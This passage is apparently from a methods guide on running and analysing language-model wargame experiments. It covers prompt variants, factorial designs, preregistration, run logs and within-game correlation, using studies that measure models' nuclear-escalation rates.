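Small additions to a wargame prompt can change the task. Suppose the original prompt reads "One of your destroyers has sunk in the strait. Choose one action from the list." A fair paraphrase is "A destroyer of yours has gone down in the strait. Pick a single action from the list." Changing the first sentence to "The enemy has sunk one of your destroyers" assigns blame, and changing the second to "Choose the action that will restore your position" adds a goal, so either change creates a new condition.

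A designer can produce many prompts with little writing by drafting two versions of every line, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. Ten lines give 1,024 combinations. A reviewer who doesn't know the hypothesis can then compare a random sample of them with the original. The designer can also ask the model factual questions after each version, such as who controls the strait, and discard wordings that lead to different answers.

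The order of menu options needs different treatment because no order is neutral. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options in their nuclear benchmark for every run, recorded each order and counted answers by their content, not their position. In the escalation scenarios, models chose each of the five positions between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. But in the two-option arms control scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever option came second 65 percent of the time. With a fixed order, part of this bias toward the second option would have looked like a preference about arms control.

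### Writing scenario variants

The nuclear benchmark is also a useful example of how to write scenarios. Two specialists in international relations drew situations from research on past crises and generalized them until they no longer described a particular event. One specialist wrote each scenario, the other reviewed it, and a third person checked it. Experts in AI evaluation then looked for wording that might push a model toward one answer.

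Jensen and colleagues called the countries "Actor A" and "Actor B" so that they could substitute real states into the same story. When the model advised North Korea, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers on average, compared with 10 percent for the United States. They don't call this a bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and different advice may be appropriate. But a launch rate measured with one country in the role may not hold for another, so a designer can either vary the country or state which one the claim covers.

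The same approach works for other features of a crisis. A template for the strait crisis might leave open the military balance, the event that starts the crisis, the presence of allies and the time left to decide. The designer sets the range of each feature, and the set of scenarios defines the kind of crisis the result covers.

Scenarios close to real history have a further problem, because the model may know what actually happened. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. They propose starting with scenarios that match the historical record exactly, then changing them step by step to find when the model stops following history.

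### Separating causes with a factorial design

Varying conditions at random shows how much results change, but showing what causes the change requires varying particular features deliberately. Each of these features is called a factor, and its possible values are called levels. A factorial design runs every combination of levels, and each combination is called a cell.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised the side that was already winning the oranium contest. The experiment combined two prompt languages with two instructions about the language of reasoning, with 30 runs in each cell. The table gives the share of runs in which the model launched.

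| | Instruction to reason in English | Instruction to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Reasoning in Japanese instead of English lowered the launch rate by 56 percentage points when the prompt was in English and by 73 when it was in Japanese, or about 65 on average. Writing the prompt in Japanese instead of English lowered the rate by 13 points when the reasoning was in English and by 30 when it was in Japanese, or about 22 on average. The paper tests the effect of prompt language only with English reasoning, where the launch rates were 93 and 80 percent, and finds no significant difference. Using all four combinations of prompt and reasoning language gives an interval of roughly 9 to 35 points for that effect, so prompt language probably matters too, though less than reasoning language.

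The two effects of reasoning language differ by 17 points. This difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its interval extends from about −9 to 42 points, so 30 runs per cell are too few to tell whether there is an interaction.

The example also shows why the conditions being compared should differ only in the factor being tested. The model launched in 40 percent of runs with the original English prompt, which had no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to reason in English raised this to 93 percent. An experimenter who compared the 37 percent for Japanese reasoning with the original 40 percent would have concluded that reasoning in Japanese made no difference.

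Effects can also vary between scenarios. In the paper's main experiment, which had no instruction about reasoning, Japanese prompts lowered Sonnet's launch rate by 7 points when its side was losing, 76 when the sides were level and 40 when its side was winning. Using the same scenarios in every condition cancels out differences that affect all conditions equally, such as one crisis being more dangerous than another, but only more scenarios can average out variation in the effect itself.

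A factorial design also needs fewer runs. Suppose a designer wants to test two factors, with 200 runs on each side of each comparison. Changing one factor at a time takes 600 runs, 200 for the baseline and 200 for each of the two changed versions. A factorial design takes 400, because every run counts toward both comparisons.

Without such a design, two causes can be impossible to separate. In the nuclear benchmark, a sentence about a threat to the state's survival always appeared with a sentence offering a nuclear strike as an option. The pair raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 points when the strike was strategic, but the design can't show which sentence caused the increase, so Jensen and colleagues treat the pair as one treatment. Payne's study mixes the deadline and the scenario in a similar way.

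### League and Dawson's border crisis

League and Dawson expected the AI players in their border crisis game to escalate, because both Payne and Rivera et al. had found escalation in earlier games. In the first version, the two states, Red and Blue, set their own goals and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations.

In the next version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons that shifted the balance slightly in its favor, but the players again found a way to settle the dispute, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson therefore suspected the game's goals as the cause, whereas Panda and Reddie had suspected the training text.

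Each version had only a few runs. If each had three, even nuclear use in every run with the goal and in none before it was added would be weak evidence that the goal made a difference (p = 0.10 by Fisher's exact test). League and Dawson also don't state whether Red still had its new weapons when it received the goal. If it did, the weapons and the goal might have led to nuclear use only in combination.

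Comparing results with earlier work is even harder because Payne's set-up differed from League and Dawson's in at least two ways. His game had specified goals, and his players chose moves from a menu instead of writing orders freely. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

To find out, they propose an experiment that would vary both features at once, with a single scenario and one model version fixed throughout the study. It would take a few hundred runs. They don't specify the number of runs per cell, but 100 would be sensible.

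| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form orders | 100 runs (like League and Dawson's two peaceful versions) | 100 runs (like their version with nuclear use) |
| Menu of moves | 100 runs (the combination that neither study tried) | 100 runs (closest to Payne's games) |

The test for an effect of goals would compare 200 runs with 200 others. At the usual 80 percent power, it could detect a difference of about 14 points from a rate near 50 percent. The interaction would have to be about 28 points to be detected with the same power. The invented rates of nuclear use below show the results that different explanations would produce.

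| Free-form, own goals | Free-form, set goals | Menu, own goals | Menu, set goals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% | Goals raise nuclear use |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% | The menu raises nuclear use |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% | Only the combination does |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Something common to all four cells, such as the model or the scenario |

League and Dawson's few runs look most like the row in which goals raise nuclear use, but they include no games with a menu.

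Only free-form orders need an adjudicator to interpret them, so switching between the two formats also changes the adjudication. One solution is to translate each free-form order into the nearest item on the menu and then apply the same rules in all four cells. The results could also depend on the wording of the goal, "Resolve the dispute on your terms", so the same 100 runs could be split among five equivalent wordings, with 20 runs each. A separate version with a peaceful goal could show whether any goal leads to escalation or only one that demands victory.

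Menus may influence models by offering a nuclear strike on every turn, or by leaving out moves they would otherwise choose. Jensen and colleagues checked for omissions by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers in the other domains. Most of the 40 alternatives the models gave were combinations of listed options or listed options with conditions attached, and only one included a nuclear element. This suggests that the menu omits compromises more often than uses of force, though the benchmark consisted of single questions and results might differ in a full game.

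### Breadth and control

League and Dawson's experiment would study one scenario in depth, whereas *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) covers many. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each ending in a question with two or three possible answers. Substituting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers put to seven models.

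The number 66,473 overstates the variety, because versions with different countries share a scenario. Most scenarios appeared fewer than 100 times, and a few appeared more than 1,500 times. The researchers therefore calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged these rates with equal weight. For confidence intervals, they resampled whole scenarios. This is a good method because each scenario's average already includes the effects of its wording and of random variation between runs. The interval therefore covers variance from scenarios, wording and runs, but not any effect of instructions common to every question.

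Each scenario had a single wording, and nobody tested paraphrases. At least two people who had not written the scenario checked it for language that might favor one answer. Chance effects of wording largely average out over 400 scenarios, but for any one scenario the benchmark can't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of its wording.

The researchers found statistically significant differences between models only in the escalation scenarios. With three options, Llama 3.1 8B recommended the use of force about 26 points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward escalation when it had two options, but not when a middle option such as a threat of force was available. These models are old and current ones may behave differently, but wargame designers still have to consider how many options they offer.

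The 400 scenarios are less useful for finding causes because they differ in many ways at once. For more control, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking an opponent who does nothing, and worst by doing nothing when the opponent attacks.

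Chupilkin changed one feature of this baseline at a time by adding a third player, telling the players that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Every game had a limit of ten periods, so the announcement changed only what the players knew. Four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Third player | Known ending | Public messages |
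|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Because only one feature changed each time, the design supports causal claims within this game. It can't reveal interactions between features, because Chupilkin tested only four of the eight possible combinations of three factors with two levels each. We don't know, for example, whether messages would still keep the peace when the players know the ending.

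Each version also had only one wording. Chupilkin argues that demanding stability across all possible prompts makes no sense, because no well-defined population of prompts exists and even trivial changes may alter the experiment. Instead, he relies on the result holding across repeated games and different models. Messing treats his prompts as a sample from all the prompts he might have used.

Nobody can sample from all possible prompts, as Chupilkin points out, but a designer can write two versions of every line and sample at random from all the combinations. The result applies to those combinations, which is a narrower claim than Messing's but a broader one than a single wording supports. Testing a few paraphrases would also have shown whether the 16-point effect of a third player depends on the sentence that introduces the player.

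### How many models

Testing one model is enough to support a claim about that model. A ministry that wants to know whether a particular system becomes more aggressive when given a goal should run that system on many scenarios and wordings. For a claim about language models in general, the number of models matters in the same way as the number of scenarios.

Chupilkin's games are good evidence about the four models he tested but much weaker evidence about others. A third player raised the rate of war by 5, 10, 20 and 30 points in the four models, an average of 16. His analysis, which allows for differences between these four models, gives a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval of about 7 to 26. Treating the four effects as a sample from a larger population of models leaves only four observations, which widens the interval to about −1 to 34.

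All four effects point in the same direction, which is some evidence of a general pattern. But if each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, four models would all agree by chance one time in eight, and it would take six models to bring that chance below 5 percent. Chupilkin also left out each model in turn and found the same ordering of the four versions. No single model was therefore responsible for the result, though this check can't show how a fifth model would behave.

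For the same number of games, it can be better to test more models with fewer runs of each. If 16 models had played each of Chupilkin's versions 5 times, the total would still have been 320 games. Assuming models differ as much as the four tested did, the margin of error for the general effect of a third player would have fallen from about 18 points to about 10.

The models should also come from different companies. Versions from one developer are likely to have similar training, so three of them provide less evidence than three unrelated models. In the experiment on prompt language, Japanese reduced nuclear launches in all three Claude models and in Gemini Pro 3.1, while the other five models launched in most runs in every language. Testing only Claude models might have suggested that Japanese has a general effect, while testing only GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max would have shown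 almost no effect. Models from the same company can also differ, as Gemini Flash 3 didn't become more restrained in Japanese.

How much models differ also depends on the subject. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. None did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer advised against it. A few models might be enough to describe the answers on proliferation, but on escalation a single model is a poor guide to the other models.

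Because researchers usually choose models deliberately, Messing treats models as fixed and does not generalize to a population of models. Other researchers can do the same by reporting each model separately and limiting their conclusions to the models they tested.

League and Dawson plan to run their experiment on a single model first and then test whether the findings generalize. They would prefer to store the models locally to avoid vendor updates, but that would exclude many of the most advanced models, which companies offer only through their own services and which decision-makers may be more likely to use. They therefore want a separate comparison of local and commercial models to see whether results from one carry over to the other.

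## Fixing the plan in advance

League and Dawson described all three versions of their border crisis game, including the two peaceful ones. If they had published only the last version, its games would have looked like evidence that the model tends to escalate.

Preregistration guards against this kind of selection. Researchers state what a study will do and what they expect to find before they carry it out (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, *Preregistering NLP Research*, 2021). Vaccaro adds in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) that the commitment should be public and cover the hypotheses, methods and analysis. Researchers usually file the plan with an online registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date. In a stricter form, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan before any results exist and agrees at that point to publish the study.

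Preregistration lets readers tell a prediction from something the researchers noticed afterwards, though a registered plan can still be a bad one. Results from testing a prediction made beforehand are called confirmatory, and all others are called exploratory. A p-value has its usual meaning only when the data had no influence on the choice of test.

### How flexible choices produce false findings

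Suppose two prompts lead to nuclear use equally often. An experimenter plays up to 100 games of each, tests for a difference at the 5 percent level after every ten games per prompt, and stops as soon as a test is significant. The chance of a false finding is about 19 percent. This is lower than the 40 percent chance for ten separate experiments because each test reuses the games from earlier tests.

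| Equally spaced looks at the data | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Fixing the number of runs in advance, or using one of the sequential designs described earlier, keeps the rate at 5 percent.

A wargame also produces many outcomes, such as nuclear use, the average escalation score, the number of turns before the first attack, and the winner. If there is no real difference between the conditions being compared, an analyst who tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result. With three unrelated outcomes and ten looks at each, the chance is about 47 percent. Outcomes of the same game are usually related, so the actual chances would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

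Excluding games can create an apparent effect even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose a model launches in 30 of 100 games under each of two prompts, and under the second prompt it also refuses to play in 40 of the other 70 games. An analyst who drops the refusals compares 30 percent (30 of 100) with 50 percent (30 of 60) and gets a p-value of about 0.01. An analyst who counts a refusal as a game without a launch finds no difference. Both rules are defensible, so the analyst has to choose one before seeing the data.

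Vaccaro showed how much such choices can change a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen just beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions produced stronger anchoring than people usually show, some produced none, and some produced the reverse. The spread reflects both chance and real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could have published any one version as a finding about "language models".

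Psychology had the same problem with human subjects. Vaccaro recounts that a large replication project in 2015 repeated published studies, 97 percent of which had reported significant results, and found significant results in 36 percent of the repeats. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration limiting selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

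### Pilot runs that reveal the answer

Human players are too expensive for anyone to run a whole study in private before registering it. But the 186-game comparison priced earlier costs about $36 on GPT-6 Luna, so a researcher could run it, look at the result and register that result as a prediction on the same day.

Vaccaro argues that cheap reruns make preregistration more necessary for language-model experiments, because researchers can easily search for a version that works and leave no trace of the search in the paper. She quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of preregistering when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Both points have merit. A dated plan proves little on its own if the researchers could already have seen the answer, so the plan should include something they could not have seen.

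Pilots should still be allowed, because designers need them to find errors in the harness, estimate run-to-run variance and choose the length of the game. Rivera and colleagues chose 14 simulated days because shorter games showed too little of the models' behavior and longer ones cost too much. A pilot can also show that a scenario is useless for the question. For example, if a model launches in every game, the scenario can't be used to test whether an added instruction raises the launch rate.

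Tuning the prompt until a game looks interesting can bias the results. Suppose a designer runs each of 15 prompt wordings ten times and keeps the one with the most launches. If the true launch rate is 20 percent for all 15, the chosen wording will show a rate of 40 percent or more about 86 percent of the time. New runs in the registered experiment correct this error, because the rate will fall back toward 20 percent.

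New runs don't correct for picking the most aggressive wording when the wordings really differ. In the previous section's invented example, the average launch rate was about a third, and the standard deviation between wordings was 17 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the most aggressive of 15 wordings would have a true rate of about 63 percent. A preregistered experiment with that wording would measure its rate precisely but still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the crisis.

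One remedy is to log every pilot run, including those with abandoned prompts and models, and attach the log to the registration. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompt versions they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. The template also allows staged plans with rules set beforehand, such as switching to a backup scenario if the model launches in more than 90 percent of pilot games. Researchers could still keep runs out of the log by using another account. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier.

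Another remedy is to hold back some scenarios and prompts. A colleague writes them, and nobody runs them until the plan is on file. The team can commit to the texts without publishing them by registering a hash of each file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the string. When the team later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged. A very short text should include a line of random characters so that outsiders can't guess it.

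A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but it can't show that nobody had already run the scenario. A team could also register ten sets of scenarios and later publish only the one that worked, so the plan has to list every hash and the team has to release the files behind all of them.

A third party can go further by holding the hidden scenarios and running the games itself, so that the designers can't stop early, rerun a disappointing batch or drop a game. This takes time and money, and the third party still tests whatever design it receives, including a main prompt that the designers may have chosen because it was dramatic.

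Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a precise rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model that a company releases. The three tested this on tasks with no true effect, such as finding AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Across 20 models, about 74 percent of the set-ups that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next. On a task about diets, the figure was about 73 percent. In their own preregistered test, six of seven such set-ups failed to reproduce the false finding on the next model.

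Part of this success may be due to chance. In the diet task, a set-up counted as producing a false finding if the model chose the second of two days as lower in calories in at least 53 percent of cases. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would reach that threshold about 31 percent of the time, and would usually miss it on the next try. The method also tests the next model, so it can't support a claim about the system a ministry already uses. It suits League and Dawson's hypothesis better, because if escalation comes from the goals in the game, the effect should appear in a new model too.

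### A model that changes or disappears

A plan that names a model is useful only while the model stays the same. Registrations should therefore give the dated version, the provider and the sampling settings, or a hash of the weights if the researchers store the model themselves. A dated version does not rule out every change. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of AI agents that play puzzle games, reran one unchanged set-up nine times in September 2026 after a first evaluation in August. All the recorded identifiers matched, but the study notes that unseen changes on the provider's side remain possible. Storing the weights removes that doubt but excludes the most advanced commercial models.

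If the harness plays one game of every condition before starting the next round, a model update halfway through the study affects all conditions about equally. The plan should also state what happens if the vendor withdraws the model. Continuing with its successor would mix two models in one result, so the safer rule is to analyze the complete rounds and report that the study ended early. The team can then repeat the experiment on the new model as a separate study.

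Repeating an experiment exactly at a later date is also informative. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reran an earlier experiment on a commercial model with the original configuration and newly generated games. The model again scored worse than its comparison, and the interval for the gap lay entirely above zero, although the format of the model's replies had changed somewhat between the two periods. The study treats persistence in other model versions as a separate question.

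### Preregistered studies of AI agents

A search of arXiv and the general web found no language-model wargame about a military crisis that was preregistered or run as a registered report. The search did not cover OSF or AsPredicted, where researchers can register a plan months before a paper appears. Researchers have preregistered studies of AI agents, however, and the difficulties in those studies are instructive.

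*Legal Is Not Good*, in which cheap models play a new strategy game on small maps, comes closest to a wargame. Its author, Federico Lucca, reserved 1,000 map seeds for development and 100 others for the test. Each pairing of players played every test map once from each side, except that the paid models used only 25 of the maps. Lucca also wrote down the results he expected, including that small models restricted to legal moves would beat a player that chooses moves at random. Instead, the random player clearly beat them, and one small model won only 10 percent of its games. Because he had recorded his expectation beforehand, readers know that the result contradicts his hypothesis.

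Lucca's plan went through nine versions in two days, each dated in the project's public code history. One batch of games failed when the accounts that paid for the models ran out of credit. The harness treated each failed request as the end of a turn, which made the models look passive. He discarded the batch, replayed all of it and described the failure in the paper, as the plan required.

Lucca cut another batch short and later extended only some of its pairings, leaving out those whose first 12 games were already one-sided. He reports this openly, but his choice of which pairings to extend depended on the results. He also rewrote the public code history before release to remove the game results, while keeping the dates. Readers have to trust him on those dates, which an independent registry would have made unnecessary. The game logs are available only on request.

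*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) contains four preregistered studies of a language model tuned for questions about aging. For the fourth, its authors filed the plan in the OSF registry with a hash and a timestamp of 07:23 UTC on November 3. The plan permitted one change of graphics card before a certain point, but any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. Such a strict rule is hard to abuse, but it gives a less scrupulous team a reason to leave small deviations unrecorded. Downgrading only the claims that a deviation could affect would reduce that temptation.

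In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned an arm to test another vendor's agent for a type of failure called collapse. Collapse didn't occur in any of 120 pilot episodes, so they dropped the arm under a stopping rule they had registered, and reported that this left their finding untested on an independent model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, the researchers declared a threshold for choosing which layers of the network to examine, but no layer in one model met it. They picked a new threshold using development data kept apart from the test, and recorded the change.

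A plan can also contain mistakes. The plan in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to train agents, called for measurements on saved versions of a model, but the team had not kept those versions. The researchers also wrote in it that the test data were never used for any decision, though they had already seen some results on them. They correct both points and admit that their log of deviations is incomplete.

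### A registration for the border crisis

League and Dawson's proposed experiment, which varies the source of the goals and the format of the moves, is a good candidate for preregistration. The table shows what a plan for a ten-turn game could contain, with illustrative numbers.

| Item | Text of the plan |
|---|---|
| What is already known | League and Dawson saw nuclear use only after giving Red a goal, in a few runs per version. The team has played 40 pilot runs, all in the attached log. None count as evidence. |
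| Claim | In this scenario, the pinned model uses nuclear weapons in more games when Red's goal is to resolve the dispute on its own terms than when both sides set their own goals. |
| Main outcome | "Yes" if either side orders a nuclear strike on the other's forces or territory within ten turns, otherwise "no". Threats and demonstrations are secondary outcomes. |
| Conditions | Set goals or own goals, with a menu or free-form orders: four cells. Five equivalent wordings in each cell. One dated model version, temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0. Hashes of all prompts, the code and the rules for translating free-form orders into menu items. |
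| Number of runs | 400 complete games: 100 per cell, 20 per wording. |
| Order of play | 20 blocks. Each block plays all 20 combinations of cell and wording once, in random order. |
| Refusals | A refusal counts as no order for that turn. The game continues and stays in the analysis. |
| Unreadable replies and server errors | The harness repeats the request once after an unreadable reply, then records no order. After a server failure it replays the whole game and keeps the partial record. |
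| Stopping rule | Play all 20 blocks. Nobody compares the conditions before the last game ends. If the vendor changes or withdraws the model, analyze only the complete blocks before that date. |
| Analysis | Difference in strike rate between the 200 games with a set goal and the 200 without, with a 95 percent interval and a two-sided test at 5 percent. |
| Result against the claim | The whole interval lies below 15 percentage points. |
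| Deviations | List each one with its date, its reason and whether the team had seen results by then. |

The definition of the outcome matters. If it were "any nuclear event", League and Dawson's peaceful first version, which included nuclear demonstrations, would count the same as the version with nuclear launches.

The rule for refusals keeps every game in the count, but like any default move it could make a tense game look calm. The plan could add that if more than 5 percent of the games in any cell contain a turn without an order, the team will report the result twice, with the affected games scored once in favor of the claim and once against it. If both versions give the same answer, the conclusion doesn't depend on how the refusals are handled.

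The last row of results needs a threshold because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. The experiment can detect a true difference of about 14 points with 80 percent power, and League and Dawson's games suggest a much larger one. If the true difference were zero and strike rates were near 50 percent, the whole interval would lie below 15 points about 85 percent of the time, so the claim has a real chance of failing. An interval from 3 to 12 points would mean that the goal has some effect, but one too small to explain the earlier games. An interval that includes both zero and 15 would be inconclusive, because it would be consistent with no effect and with one as large as the threshold.

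The plan should also list the other analyses that a reasonable person might have chosen. These could combine three outcomes (strikes only, strikes or demonstrations, and any nuclear threat or use) with two treatments of games with missing orders (keep or drop). The team reports all six combinations. If the sign of the difference changes among them, the claim depends on these choices, whatever the main test shows. Vaccaro recommends committing in advance to the whole set and to a rule for combining the results. But all six results come from the same games, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six experiments. The designers also choose the list, so they can leave out an analysis that might weaken their claim.

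### The run log and the files to publish

The harness should write the log while it plays, including pilots, crashes and abandoned games, because missing entries often can't be added afterwards. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), which simulates markets with language models, the program never set or recorded the model's sampling seed or context length. For some batches, nobody recorded the server software version either. The simulation's own seeds were kept, but they fix only the starting conditions, so identical seeds don't imply identical replies. A later part of the study records all these settings. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) stores the exact model version, decoding rule, code version and file checksums for each run, and a hash of the prompt with each reply.

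| What to log for a wargame | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| Run number, condition, block, start and end time | Whether any game is missing, and whether results changed over time |
| Model version requested and version returned by the service | Whether the model stayed the same |
| Temperature, top-p, seed, token limits, code version | Whether the settings matched the plan |
| Full text of every prompt and reply | What the model actually read and wrote |
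| Retries, refusals, timeouts and default moves | Whether the harness made some of the decisions |
| Dice rolls and every adjudicator ruling | Whether chance or the adjudicator produced the outcome |
| Tokens used | The cost of repeating the study |

Complete logs also let researchers investigate questions they hadn't planned. After his small models lost to the random player, Lucca rebuilt 800 games from their logs and found that the models usually ended their turns early, with units idle and money unspent. One model averaged 0.9 actions per turn besides ending it and another averaged 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player. *Legal Is Not Good* presents this explanation for the losses as exploratory because Lucca developed it after seeing the results.

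After the study, the team should publish the plan with all its amendments, the prompts that match the registered hashes, the harness and analysis code, a table with one row per run, and the transcripts, including those from the pilots. Some material has to stay private. For example, Lamparth and colleagues released their data and code but withheld information that could identify the human players.

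Publishing the code doesn't replace a plan, because the code doesn't show how many prompts, models or scoring rules the researchers tried before settling on the version in the paper. Payne put the code for his simulation and the full results online, so that other researchers can examine the games and run more of them. But as Vaccaro points out about computational research in general, released code lets others repeat only the published version.

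### Plans and exploratory games

The strongest objection to preregistering wargames is that the surprises are often the most valuable part. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says games can't predict the future but can bring out tradeoffs and help people study unlikely events with severe consequences. A designer who must declare every outcome in advance may stop looking for unexpected moves. League and Dawson found their hypothesis by changing the game when it surprised them, which a fixed plan would not have allowed.

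Vaccaro takes this concern seriously, but replies that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprising result is more convincing once a preregistered follow-up has confirmed it. This works well for language models because follow-ups are easy to run.

If journals and sponsors come to treat the label "exploratory" as a mark of inferior work, designers will have a reason to register safe, narrow questions. Detailed plans also take time to write and sometimes commit a team to an analysis that it later sees is poor. Vaccaro accepts these drawbacks and would allow a team to depart from its plan if it discloses and justifies the change.

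Her reply is weaker for a game with senior officials, because there may be no second game to confirm the surprise. A detailed statistical plan would add little there, but the organizers can still spend an hour beforehand writing down what they expect the officials to do, and file the dated note. If an official then makes a move that is not on the list, the note is evidence that the move surprised the organizers.

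## Analysing games whose turns and players are linked

The formulas for sample size assumed that each game yields one result, but a game with eight nations and 14 days also yields 112 daily scores and hundreds of orders and messages. Counting each of these as a separate observation makes the sample look more than a hundred times larger than the number of games. Observations from the same game are linked, however, and the mistake of treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. It makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small, so chance differences look like findings.

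### How one game links its scores

In one game of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 played Red, one of several nations named after colors. It wrote that Blue had launched a nuclear attack on Orange, and that Purple, White and Pink had armed themselves and acquired nuclear weapons in response to Orange's aggression. Red then formed an alliance with Orange. These moves raised several nations' escalation scores, and all of them go back to the same few events. Without Orange's aggression, most of them would probably not have happened. The six nations' scores are therefore closer to one observation of a crisis than to six.

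Turns are linked because the harness writes each day's events into the next day's prompts. Messages are linked because one message, such as a threat, can prompt another. Giving each nation a different model wouldn't remove these links, because the models would still react to each other. Averages over messages also give more weight to games with more messages.

The within-game correlation measures how strongly scores in the same game are linked. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between games. It ranges from 0, where one nation's score gives no information about the others in its game, to 1, where all scores in a game are the same.

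### The design effect

Suppose each game yields m scores, each with variance σ², and any two scores from the same game have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² from the scores themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the game's average:

variance of a game's average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent scores, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. The design effect is the factor by which correlation between the scores multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent scores that would estimate the mean as precisely.

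With ten games of eight players and a correlation of 0.5 between scores from the same game, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 80 scores therefore carry as much information as 80/4.5, or about 18, independent scores. The true standard error is √4.5, or about 2.1, times the one calculated by treating all 80 scores as independent. An analyst who used that smaller standard error to compare two identical conditions at the 5 percent level would get a "significant" difference about 36 percent of the time.

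| Data | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 games, 8 scores each | 80 | 47 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 games, 112 scores each | 1,120 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 games, 8 scores each | 160 | 94 | 36 | 20 |

Scoring every nation on every day instead of once per game adds 1,040 scores, but at a correlation of 0.5 they add only as much information as two independent scores. However many players and turns a game has, ten games can't provide more information than 10/ρ independent scores, where ρ is the correlation. Playing ten more games doubles the information at any correlation. The formula assumes the same correlation for every pair of scores, though scores from neighboring days are usually more alike than scores from distant ones.

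The analyst can estimate the correlation between players in the same game from the data. Suppose the ten games have an average score of 5.0, the eight players' scores within a game have a variance of 6, and the ten game averages have a variance of 6.75. Differences between players account for 6/8 = 0.75 of that 6.75, which leaves 6 for real differences between games. The correlation is therefore 6/(6 + 6) = 0.5. The correct 95 percent interval for the average score is about 3.1 to 6.9, whereas treating the 80 scores as independent gives an interval of about 4.2 to 5.8, which is too narrow.

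### One score per game

The simplest remedy is to reduce each game to one number before doing any statistics. In the example, the analyst averages the eight players in each game, which leaves ten numbers with a variance of 6.75. Their mean has a standard error of √(6.75/10), or 0.82. The interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, as for any ten observations, and runs from 3.1 to 6.9. The analyst doesn't need to know the correlation, because the spread of the game averages already reflects it.

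The number that summarises each game can be an average, a maximum, the score on the last day, or a yes or no for nuclear use. Different summaries can lead to different conclusions, so the choice belongs in the preregistered plan. If some games stop early, for instance at the first nuclear strike, a total over all days could make the most violent games look mild because they have fewer days to add up.

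Shrivastava and colleagues reduced the 190 comparisons in each simulation to one inconsistency score. Each answer appears in 19 of those comparisons, so the comparisons are heavily linked.

### Resampling whole games

Some quantities can't be averaged game by game so easily, such as the share of all actions that were violent, or the weights in a fitted formula. The bootstrap still works for these if it draws games instead of actions:

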